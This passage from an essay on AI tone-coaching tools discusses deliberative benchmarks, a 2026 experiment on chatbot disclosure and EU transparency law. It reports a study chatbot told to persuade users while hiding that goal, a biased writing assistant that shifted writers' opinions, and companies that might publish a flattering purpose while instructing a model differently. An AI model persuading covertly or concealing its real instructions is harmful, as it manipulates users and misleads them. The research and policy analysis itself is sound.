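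Sanders and Young would object to the choice of standard. A deliberative poll is a moderated discussion with expert briefings and an agenda the participants did not set, so using it as the benchmark takes a side in their dispute with Gutmann and Thompson. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and that someone has to select the briefing material. Their benchmark also measures opinions rather than manners. To audit a civility coach this way, someone would need recordings of how people spoke after good deliberation and would have to decide which of those conversations were good.

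### Telling people what the tool is for

Disclosure requires less agreement, since people can use the information however they like. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what kind of disclosure makes a difference. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and to conceal that goal. A random third of the participants saw no disclosure, a third saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions.

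| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. Seeing the instructions cut the chatbot's influence by about half. People who saw them argued back more, found the chatbot more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

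This is good evidence that purpose matters more than identity when people talk directly to a chatbot. It is less clear whether the same holds for a coaching tool. The instructions that participants read included an order to hide the goal, which could itself make people suspicious, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not separate the effect of the purpose from that of the concealment. An instruction such as "Suggest a version without personal insults" might not alarm people, and they could reasonably keep accepting the advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also note that people may stop reading such notices once they have seen many of them.

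In the Cornell experiments, by contrast, warning writers that their AI assistant was biased did not stop it from shifting their opinions. The British participants saw the chatbot's exact position and method, which may be easier to resist than an unspecified bias. If so, a coaching tool should display the rule it applied. A message such as "We flag comments that resemble ones your neighbours have reported" lets the resident decide whether he cares what those neighbours think, while "Our system thinks this may be hurtful" gives him little to judge.

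Honest disclosure of purpose made people think worse of the campaign, so companies have a reason to avoid it. A company could also publish a flattering purpose and give the model different instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

### What EU law requires

European Union law has so far concentrated on whether people know they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot makers to ensure that they do, unless this is obvious. The European Commission sets out its reading of the article in *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The rule covers a chatbot that discusses a draft with its writer, but not autocomplete or AI help with a message that a person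 then sends. The councillor therefore has no right under this rule to know that AI softened the resident's complaint.

Article 50 also requires the makers of generative tools to mark AI text in a form that machines can detect. Tools already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The European Commission exempts grammar correction and minor polishing, but not rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Correcting the resident's spelling would therefore need no mark, but replacing "You idiots" with "I'm disappointed" and deleting the remark about real jobs probably would.

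The mark is meant for software, however, and a human reader may never see it. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve such marks but does not require them to. Organisations that publish AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Residents who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to label their text.

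The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, but defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A tone checker that infers anger only from typed words is outside this definition, so an employer could run one on staff messages without breaking that ban. Tools that grade students' arguments may face more demanding rules, because the Act treats AI that evaluates learning as high-risk. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement of these high-risk rules to 2 December 2027.

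The law gives much less guidance on how a tool may change the opinion in a user's text. The makers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, but Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether these makers must also check that their models don't push users' texts towards one side. Developers of the largest models must also reduce systemic risks, but these probably don't include biased edits.

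The Digital Services Act gives outsiders more ways to scrutinize platforms. It requires independent audits of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and gives approved researchers access to data. Enforcement is less certain. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support an independent body for researchers' data access.

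The same Act requires platforms to describe their moderation tools in their terms and to give reasons when they restrict a post. The resident can dismiss the reminder, so it doesn't restrict his post and the duty to give reasons probably doesn't apply. He can learn from the terms that the platform uses such a tool, but he has no clear right to know which words triggered the reminder, who labelled similar comments as hurtful or where the company set the threshold.
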